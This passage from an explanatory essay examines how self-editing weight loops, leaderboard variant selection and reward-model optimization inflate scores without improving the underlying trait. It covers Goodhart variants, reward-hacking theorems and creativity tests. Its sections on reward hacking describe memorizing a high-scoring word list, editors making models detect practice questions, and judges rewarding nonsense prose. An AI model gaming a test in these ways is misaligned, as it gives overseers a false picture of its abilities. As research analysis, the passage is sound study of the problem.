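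Under the shuffled interface, validation accuracy fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign that kept edits often hurt the model. Some surely did, but a score based on 256 questions also varies by chance, and a useless edit would lower it about half the time. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the kept edits were harmful and how many were useless. Either way, the rule kept many edits it should have rejected. With the larger batches of the ordered interface, accuracy on the MATH problems still fell in a third of the rounds that kept an edit.

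#### What the editor seemed to know

The proposal behind the 61.0% model included multiplying 16 weights by −1.979, a mean the model had just read from another tensor. The model's output described this as correcting an earlier mistake in which someone had multiplied these weights by −1.9795, but correcting that would have required dividing. Another kept edit came with the explanation "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from an answer to a maths problem.

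Of the 11,580 proposals the model made, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke an explicit instruction. The program kept 12% of the valid ones. When the tensors were listed in layer order, 62% of valid edits went to the first layer listed, which held 4.4% of the tensors. That layer received 2.9% of valid edits when the order was random.

This habit turned out to be useful. All 15 selected models from the ordered interface had a change to the same small tensor in the first layer, which controls how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in that layer. None of the nine selected models from the shuffled interface did, and the best of those scored 31.9% on GSM8K. Ling and colleagues designed the ordered interface after seeing the shuffled results. They didn't try reversing the list, so part of the improvement from 31.9% to 61.0% may come from their putting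 a good target at the top.

### Random proposals and a frozen editor

If lucky proposals produce the gains, a program that proposes edits at random might do as well. Ling and colleagues tested this using the shuffled interface's rules and the same number of edits. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8%, slightly above the 31.9% from self-editing. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement at first and reached 13.6% with about 70% more edits. The model's proposals therefore did better than random ones on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K. No one has run random search under the ordered interface, so the 61.0% result has no such baseline.

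In a second comparison, which bears directly on recursive self-improvement, a frozen copy with the original weights proposed every edit while only the solver changed. On average the results looked much like those of self-editing, so becoming a better solver had not made the model a clearly better editor.

The researchers also applied 352 random edits to the original model, one at a time, and scored each on 128 GSM8K questions. To measure how much the score varied by chance, they reran the unedited model with new random seeds and found the range that contained the middle 90% of the changes in its score. If the edits had no effect, about 18 would land above this range and 18 below. Instead, 24 landed above and 78 below, so random edits did harm far more often than good, though a few still helped. The researchers rescored the best eight on 512 further questions and then tested the winner, which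 scored 22.3%. In the same evaluation, the two edits that Astra had designed for this model in the MIT experiments scored 22.0% and 66.9%.

Random search has also done well in work on images. In *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that edit the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example so that a request for a cat produces a green cat. In their main method, the language model received its first program's results and then wrote a second program. The edited generator drew the right subject with the right change 74.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a random search over conventional edits with the same number of candidates.

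Programs that Astra wrote in one attempt did better and beat a hand-written method by 10.0 points on newly written scenes. But Gao and colleagues made 288 comparisons. Under the strictest correction for that number, there is a 34% chance that at least one comparison would show a result this large even if no method really differed. They call the result exploratory. Searching many comparisons for a good result can turn up a lucky one, just as testing many edits in a loop can.

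#### Later rounds

A loop that improved the editor should keep producing gains. Ling and colleagues let the best models from the shuffled interface continue under the ordered one. One model rose from 28.7% to 62.2% on GSM8K after eight more rounds. Another started at 8.3% on MATH-500, and its best continuation reached 28.4% after four rounds. Most of these gains came soon after the switch, when the runs found the useful tensor in the first layer.

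Runs that the researchers had chosen in advance then stalled. On GSM8K they gained little after the fourth round, and the best of them fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. Three runs on MATH-500 started from models that had already had four ordered rounds. After eight more rounds, one had gained three points, one was back where it started and one had fallen from 28.4% to 23.4%. The program kept accepting edits throughout. Across all 12 eight-round runs on the MATH problems, the accepted edits left validation accuracy unchanged on average.

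All of this concerns one small model with an unusual weakness, which is that it tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. In a model without a fault so easy to fix, edits would probably have smaller true effects, so luck would account for a larger share of each apparent gain.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can select on luck in the same way when they choose which version of a model to release. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model that then became public entered the leaderboard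 in second place. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To show the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation they ran, testing 20 different versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper lists the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions.

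LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is right, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from the noise.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena give similar estimates of how much luck alone raises the best score among identical versions. With n votes, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. For 50 identical versions, Singh and colleagues multiply this by √(2 ln 50) and get a bias of about 18 points. That formula overstates the bias when there are few versions. The exact average for the highest of 50 draws is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, and LMArena reports about 11 from its own analysis.

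The larger figures come from versions whose true scores differ. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators object that the simulation mixes these differences with luck, and argue that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair criticism of the word "bias". In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so by the formula for a winner's true gain, about 91% of the winner's lead would be real.

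If one company chooses the best of 27 versions and another submits its only one, the first can rank higher even when its models are worse on average. LMArena replies that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew they could test privately.

The operators first stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest.

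New votes reduce the part of a score that is due to luck, because they are cast after the version is chosen. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. If the score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias to about 7 points. A score based only on the new votes would remove the bias.

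### When a reused test stays reliable

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had made image recognition tests unreliable. Researchers had been improving their models on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

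Accuracy fell on the new test sets, but later models lost less than earlier ones, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than one point on the new one. If reuse had mostly led researchers to fit the old test images, later models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in contests on Kaggle, a data-science platform where entrants can repeatedly check their work against a public test set. The 2025 paper itself studied the automatic tuning of settings such as a learning rate. In about 40% of tuning runs it found overtuning, which happens when the search ends with a setting that does worse on new data than one it had already found. Automatic search is therefore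 less safe than the Kaggle result might suggest.

In a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which had close to 2,000 participants, one team led the public ranking but fell to eighth in the final one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the fall to the team's having "played" the public ranking by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. A propose-test-keep loop makes the same kind of adjustments fully automatically.

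*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers an explanation for why reusing a test often does little harm. If people use the test only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above the previous best, they learn little about its particular questions, and small lucky gains don't count. A larger test also makes lucky gains smaller. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 questions, even the best of 1,000 useless edits appears to gain only 1.6 points.

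These conditions can hold for weight editing if the test is large and the loop ignores small gains. The shuffled interface, where one extra right answer in 64 was enough to keep an edit, does not come close to meeting them. The reassuring studies also concern image classifiers and data-science contests. A language model may have been trained on the test questions, which can inflate its score before any tuning starts.

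## Why a test score and the trait behind it come apart

A longer test reduces luck, but it does nothing about a preference built into the test. If a judge of short stories likes long ones, a model that writes longer stories will score higher on ten stories and on ten million. Write

M = T + E

where M is now the score on an unlimited supply of questions, T is the trait expressed in points on the same scale, and E is whatever else the test rewards, such as length. Any score splits up this way, since E is just M − T. What matters is how E behaves when a loop picks edits for their M.

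### How much of a gain belongs to the trait

Suppose each edit changes T and E by independent random amounts that each average zero. The loop measures only M, the sum of T and E. If both changes follow the same distribution, an edit that raises M by 10 points raises T by 5 on average, because the two changes must add up to 10 and neither is expected to be larger than the other.

When both follow bell curves of different widths, the trait's share depends on the variances (squared standard deviations). In the form that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive,

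expected gain in T = gain in M × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

This is the formula for a lucky winner's true gain, with E in place of luck.

If both standard deviations are 3 points, the highest-scoring of 12 edits raises the score M by 6.9 points on average and the trait T by 3.5. The highest-scoring of 1,000 raises M by 13.8 and T by 6.9. The gain in score is about twice the gain in the trait in both cases, but the longer search still produces a better model on average.

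This result depends on large values of E being as rare as large values of T. E could instead have the same variance but heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common. If E follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, about 1 edit in 600 raises E by five standard deviations or more, while only 1 in 3.5 million raises T by that much, so a very high score almost always comes from E.

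| Gain in M | Expected gain in T, both bell curves | Expected gain in T, heavy-tailed E |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

All gains are in standard deviations of T. In the last column, a higher score predicts a larger gain up to a score of about 3, and a smaller gain after that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this reversal a strong Goodhart's law. They find it occurs when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law.

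In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens to the average T when only cases scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. If T and E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average T among the remaining cases falls back to its average before selection. If E's tail instead thins out faster than any exponential curve, and T has no upper limit, the average T among them grows without bound.

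A score in per cent can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because it stops at 100, but a rare shortcut can have a similar effect if it raises the score more than any real improvement in the trait does. Suppose T has a standard deviation of 3 points across edits, and 1 edit in 1,000 also uses a shortcut that adds 40 points to the score and is unrelated to the trait. The highest-scoring of 12 edits improves T by 4.8 points on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by 6.8. With 1,000 edits the average drops to 4.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one edit uses the shortcut, and the loop will keep such an edit.

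Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for texts that this reward model overrated found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model would practically never have written it. These results are mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because the researchers could see only the total score, not the error in it, and they think that error and true quality are probably not independent in practice.

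### Four ways the link fails

Real edits often violate the convenient assumption of independence. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing for a measure weakens its relationship to the goal.

The calculation with two bell curves is an example of the regressional variant, in which selecting for M also selects for E. For example, a memory test might have too many questions about names and dates. Some edits help the model retain facts in general, and others help only with names and dates. The highest-scoring edit will tend to improve recall of names and dates more than recall of other facts. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but its effect is mild. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount the score.

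In the extremal variant, tuning pushes the model into a region where the old relationship between score and trait no longer holds. Suppose a judge was trained on ordinary stories, where longer stories usually had more developed ideas. An edit that weakens the model's signal for ending a story will at first produce fuller stories. A stronger edit produces padding, yet the judge's score keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two reasons for this. The judge may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that levels off. Or the way the model writes may change, for instance if it starts to repeat itself beyond a certain length. A fixed discount on the score can't correct for this, because data from ordinary stories gives little indication of where the change will come.

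The causal variant occurs when an edit changes something that merely accompanied the trait. Models often write "let me verify this" when they check their work, so the phrase predicts correct answers. An edit could make the phrase more likely without making the model check anything. A judge that rewards signs of care would then give a higher score even though the trait hasn't changed.

A test score can also become less informative about a trait after an edit fixes a problem that affected both. A small model that gets stuck in loops will do badly on mathematics and on any other test with long answers, so its scores on these tests rise and fall together. An edit that stops the loops improves them all. But once every answer finishes, looping no longer makes the scores move together, so a further gain in mathematics is weaker evidence of a gain elsewhere.

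The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. If a program rewards an editor for every edit the program keeps, the editor might make the model recognise the format of the practice questions and take special care only with those. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the possibly untrue story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed the snakes.

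These variants often occur together, and a single final score can't distinguish them. The shape of the curve as pressure increases can help. In the bell-curve version of the regressional variant, T keeps rising with M, but more slowly, so a fall in T must have another cause.

### Measuring the peak

Plotting such a curve requires knowing T, so Gao and colleagues built an artificial setting in which T was known. They chose a reward model with six billion weights as the "gold" judge and defined its score as T. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those comparisons. The smaller models' scores served as the proxy M. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers for high M and recorded the gold score along the way.

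They measured optimisation pressure by how far the model's answers had moved from the original model's. If an answer y had probability Q(y) before tuning and P(y) after it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. For a model that can only answer yes or no, a move from 50% yes to 75% yes gives 0.75 · log(1.5) + 0.25 · log(0.5) = 0.13. No change gives 0. Gao and colleagues use the square root, d = √KL, as the distance.

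One of their two methods leaves the weights alone. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method is reinforcement learning. With the original model's gold score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline takes hold. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where R has its highest value, α²/(4β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration:

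| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score rises all the way down this table, so anyone who watched only M would see no reason to stop. The reinforcement-learning curve also peaks, at log d = α/β − 1. Its formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep slope.

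Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. The size of the model being tuned mattered surprisingly little. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at nearly the same distance, although the larger one had less to gain.

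The researchers attribute the part of the proxy's gain missing from α to the regressional variant. They attribute most of β to the extremal variant, because a reward model is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. This is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiment did not isolate the mechanisms. The researchers expected no adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to strategically manipulate a proxy.

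Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a distance d that is safe for one method may be too large or too small for another. No one has fitted these curves to a loop that writes weights directly. Doing so would require measuring how much the answers change, because the number of altered weights is a poor guide to that.

#### Later tests of the curves

There is better evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formulas. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the truth, they found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods. A quadratic in d had a similar error, so the logarithm may not mean much. Correcting for length, a familiar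 source of E, did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Some theory supports the best-of-n result. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian et al., 2025) cites a proof that best-of-n sampling overoptimises at large n when the reward model's error stays fixed. The paper also treats log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper limit on the KL divergence, so distances calculated from it may be somewhat too large.

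The most substantial revision concerns how much the proxy has to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores but could not find a clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log C, K) )

where C is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the permitted KL. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is small, there is unused information in the data. Once K exceeds about log C, extra movement brings no further benefit and may do harm. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log C) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

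Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this law using a gold judge with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to choose from. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log C explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and plain log C explained 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result. C itself explained only 57.1%. When the researchers added realistic noise to the comparisons, plain log C fitted slightly better for that proxy. There is therefore good evidence that the peak grows slowly with C, but much weaker evidence that it follows the square root of log C.

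Their theory also shows that the true reward doesn't have to peak and then fall. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparison data. Raising this proxy can't lower the expected true reward, because the two are equal on average under any policy the data can inform. The gain levels off and stays level. This proxy would give an unfamiliar answer an average rating. Trained reward models often extrapolate instead, which is one reason the true reward falls in practice.

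None of these experiments accounts for error in the gold judge, which is itself a network whose scores may not match what people want. A curve that peaks at d = 2 when the gold judge does the scoring could peak earlier when a person does.

### What the theorems prove

An experiment can only show that a particular proxy failed or survived at the pressures tried. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy would be safe under any amount of pressure. They call two measures hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. For a score M and a trait T, that means there are two behaviours π and π′ with

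M(π) < M(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a pair of measures hackable if a change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that when behaviour can vary continuously, every pair is hackable unless the two measures rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant.

In a simplified version of the argument, suppose M and T agree on the best and the worst behaviour, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. A system that randomly follows the best behaviour 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time scores 0.6 on both. Now take any behaviour on which the measures differ, say with M = 0.7 and T = 0.5. Switching to it from the random system raises M and lowers T. This can be ruled out only if M and T are equal for every behaviour, in which case M would not be a proxy.

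When the list of possible behaviours is finite, a useful and safe proxy always exists. One of the paper's examples is a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that earns more reward leaves fewer rooms clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning only the other two rooms. A loop that compares a few hundred edits also has a finite list, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that its score is hackable. But the fact that a safe score exists isn't evidence that the loop uses one.

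Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A pair counts as hackable even if no search would ever find the harmful behaviour. The definition also applies to rewards that add up over individual actions, which may not describe creativity, because a story's originality depends partly on what else the model writes.

#### When the score leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a score that covers only some of the things people value, where all of those things compete for limited resources. Their main result gives conditions under which raising any such score far enough makes the overall outcome arbitrarily bad.

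A simplified version of their example has two attributes. Let a be the originality of a model's ideas and b their usefulness, with T = a + b, and suppose the model's capacity limits them to a² + b² ≤ 100. The test measures only originality, so M = a.

| Originality (a), the score | Usefulness (b) | Trait (a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
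| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the trait improves, because the model has little originality and plenty of usefulness to trade for it. The trait peaks when the two are equal. After that, each further point of originality reduces usefulness by more than a point, and the final model is worse than the first. Usefulness ends at its minimum, as another of the paper's theorems requires whenever the tuning settles on a final state.

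Here the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. The main theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall low enough to matter. It also requires trade-offs in which going too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, usually because of diminishing returns. Both are assumptions about the world, and no one has shown that they hold for a language model's capacity.

A model with a fault may also start well inside the limit, say at a = 2.8 and b = 5, where an edit can raise originality without reducing usefulness. The repairs that stop a small model from looping are more like this than like a trade-off between the two. The theorem becomes relevant once the easy repairs have been made.

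#### A correlation that holds at the start

Designers usually choose a score because it correlated with the trait in cases they had already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this practice. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, meaning the system's behaviour before tuning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Under it, a system that gains 10 points of the trait and then loses 4 is not reward hacking, because it is still 6 points above where it started.

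In one traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because higher speeds are associated with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. But a policy that optimised speed did worse on the true reward than typical human driving.

Suppose tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + ε(M − M̄), where M is the answer's test score, M̄ is the original average score, and ε is a small positive number. The average of the trait T then changes by exactly ε · Cov(M, T). This covariance has the same sign as the correlation between M and T, so if the correlation is positive, a small step of this kind raises the average trait. After the step, the model gives different answers, and the covariance among those may be smaller or negative. The original correlation is also no evidence about answers the original model almost never gave.

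Even a proxy error confined to one situation can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching a goal and then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct everywhere except in one intermediate state on the way to the goal, where it gives one twentieth of the goal's reward, so the error looks negligible when judged by its size in a typical state. If the goal is worth 100 points and the system reaches it about once in 1,000 steps, it averages 0.1 points per step. By staying in the intermediate state, it collects 5 points per step from the proxy and never reaches the goal.

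### When a proxy stays useful

Most of these results show that a proxy can fail, but not how often. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately gave learning systems flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues also wrote in 2022 that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care. In the curves of Gao and colleagues, the true score rises before it falls, so stopping near the peak gives a real improvement even with an imperfect proxy.

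*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows for this possibility in theory by adding a benign form of the law to the strong and weak ones. It also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, which is useful because independence is the least realistic part of the heavy-tail results. An error that depends on the trait can do less harm than an independent one, for example if better stories are also longer for good reasons, or more harm if the edits that raise E most are the ones that damage T.

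Whether tuning helps depends first on the largest values of E that the search can reach. A small, capped score bonus for length makes tuning somewhat less efficient. A rare shortcut worth 40 points can dominate the search, and how soon this happens depends on how many edits the search tries and how varied they are. A dozen small changes to one setting may never find the shortcut, while an automated search that can freely change every weight is much more likely to find it.

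Whether the score tracks the trait also depends on whether the trait can still improve without a sacrifice elsewhere. When a model fails for one simple reason, most ways of raising the score involve fixing that problem, so even a crude test favors the right changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for models that can no longer improve one attribute without giving up some of another. They show that small gains in the score are real gains if the score covers the attributes in which an improvement is currently worth the most, and the system gives up other things only where this raises the score. In the table above, originality is the right thing to reward until a reaches 7.1. Beyond that point, an improvement in usefulness is worth more, and continuing to reward originality does harm.

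A test can therefore work well for one stretch of tuning and badly for the next, even if its questions stay the same. Success with earlier edits is weaker evidence about later ones than it looks, particularly if the earlier edits fixed faults and the later ones have to make one thing worse to improve another.

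## Tuning for creativity tests

Psychologists designed creativity tests for people who take them once, without practicing or seeing the scoring rule. A tuning loop runs the same test thousands of times and keeps the weight changes that raise the score.

### How psychologists score creativity

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to an open question. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which the psychologist E. Paul Torrance published in 1966, include verbal tasks, such as improving a toy, and drawing tasks, such as completing an unfinished figure. Scorers count the relevant ideas, give credit for uncommon ones and rate the amount of detail. Torrance followed up children who had taken early versions and found that the higher scorers tended to report more creative achievements as adults.

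The Alternative Uses Task asks for as many uses as possible for a common object, such as a brick or a rubber band. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, scored it in three ways. Fluency is the number of uses a person lists in two minutes, and flexibility is the number of categories those uses cover. For originality, a use earns no points if more than 10% of participants gave it, one point for 3 to 10%, two for 1 to 3%, and three for less than 1%. Tying up hair with a rubber band earned no points, while using it as dental floss earned three. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* describes a scheme that also rates whether each idea is usable. *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites several studies in which scores on the task had moderate to large correlations with real achievements in the arts and sciences.

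Olson and colleagues wanted a test that a program could score without comparing participants. Their Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. The program keeps the first seven valid words and looks each one up in GloVe, a table that gives every word a list of numbers reflecting the contexts in which it appears across billions of web pages. If v and w are the lists for two words, the semantic distance between the words is

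1 − (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v · w is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |v| is the length of v. The distance is 0 for words with identical lists and about 1 for unrelated words. Seven words make 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance times 100:

DAT = 100 × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₁) / 21

One participant wrote bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree. The distances, already multiplied by 100, were:

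| | bag | bee | burger | feast | office | shoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bee | 77 | | | | | |
| burger | 74 | 76 | | | | |
| feast | 85 | 77 | 61 | | | |
| office | 81 | 90 | 86 | 92 | | |
| shoes | 50 | 86 | 86 | 89 | 79 | |
| tree | 73 | 59 | 86 | 73 | 78 | 80 |

The 21 distances add up to 1,638, so the score is 1,638/21 = 78, which is about average. If the participant had replaced "bag" with a word at a distance of 95 from each of the other six, the total would have been 1,768 and the score 84.2. That one change would have raised the score by almost one standard deviation, which was 6.35 points in the first group of participants.

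A list of body parts scored 50, and the list "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95. Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum, but the vectors for seven words can't all point in opposite directions from one another, so the highest possible average is about 117.

### What the validation covers

Among 141 Australian students, the correlation between DAT scores and originality on the Alternative Uses Task was 0.32. Among the 57 who had followed the instructions closely and used no particular strategy, it was 0.50. In a second, unscreened group, it was again 0.32. In a larger online study, where participants named only one use for each of two objects, it was only 0.13.

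A correlation of 0.32 means the two tests share about a tenth of their variation. That is weak, but the older creativity tests correlated no more strongly with one another. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between attempts two weeks apart.

All of this evidence comes from comparing people who had no feedback on their scores. The test's creators write on their *Frequently asked questions* page that they accept only a person's first score, because someone who has seen the distances can more easily inflate the next one. They also mention that some people have taken the test more than 3,000 times, which would be an ordinary number of attempts for a tuning loop.

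The test may measure how well a person resists thinking of "dog" after "cat". A language model learns from text much like the text used to train GloVe, so finding words that rarely appear together is close to what its training taught it. According to the same page, GPT-4 outscored people in a comparison with 100,000 participants, but this may be weak evidence of its creativity.

Fluency means even less, since a model will list 200 uses for a brick if asked. Tests award points for originality on the assumption that a rare answer had to be invented, but *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes much of the apparent creativity of language models to the human writing on the web.

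### Higher scores without more creativity

The simplest way to raise a DAT score is to learn one good list. A model that always answers with hippo, jumper and the other five words above will score 95 every time. The test has only one question, so there are no held-out questions that could reveal the memorized list. Training would have to change the model very little, since it only needs to make one list more probable.

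Using rare words is another shortcut. Olson and colleagues exclude proper nouns and technical terms for this reason, but an ordinary dictionary still contains many obscure nouns.

A test can also reward rare answers that aren't useful. Almost nobody would suggest using a rubber band as a tax return, so the idea would earn three points for originality unless a scorer rejected it as impossible. The DAT doesn't require useful answers, and Olson and colleagues concede that it covers originality better than appropriateness. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2021) compared semantic distance with human ratings in a task where people respond to a noun with a verb. Distance correlated almost perfectly with ratings of novelty and appropriateness but only moderately with ratings of creativity, so an excellent measure of novelty doesn't necessarily measure creativity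 well.

### Judges that reward nonsense

Stories are harder to score by formula, so researchers often use another language model to rate them. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, began publishing tests of GPT-5 as a judge in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes his later tests, which extend to GPT-5.4.

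Heilig started with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of ten for literary quality. One of the most extreme began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even when their reasoning features were on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed its rating, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

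A loop with such a judge would tend to keep edits that push stories towards this vocabulary. Some readers suspect that training with automated judges has already had a similar effect on GPT-5's fiction, teaching it to write prose that other models rate highly but people find empty. Heilig's results make this plausible, but they come from testing GPT as a reader rather than a writer, and they don't show how OpenAI trained it. The work had not been peer reviewed, and The Star doesn't mention a panel of people rating the same sentences. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, accepted that the effect could short-circuit a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different.

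After the first tests, Heilig noticed that GPT had started calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If he is right, a good result on those phrases no longer shows that the underlying preference has gone, and only new phrases could test for it.

### Three ways to reward creativity

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained on people's preferences. They collected more than 200,000 answers to creativity tests, together with human ratings, and turned part of the English data into 42,058 pairs. Each pair has a higher-rated and a lower-rated answer to the same prompt. Ordinary preference training makes the higher-rated answer more probable relative to the other one. Creative Preference Optimization also gives each pair a weight:

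weight = λ₁ · diversity + λ₂ · novelty + λ₃ · surprise + λ₄ · quality

The model learns more from pairs with a large weight, and the λs set how much each term counts. A program computes all four terms for the higher-rated answer:

- Diversity is its average semantic distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt.
- Novelty compares the average distance between the words inside the answer with that of the other answers.
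- Surprise is high when another language model finds the answer improbable.
- Quality is the score from a reward model.

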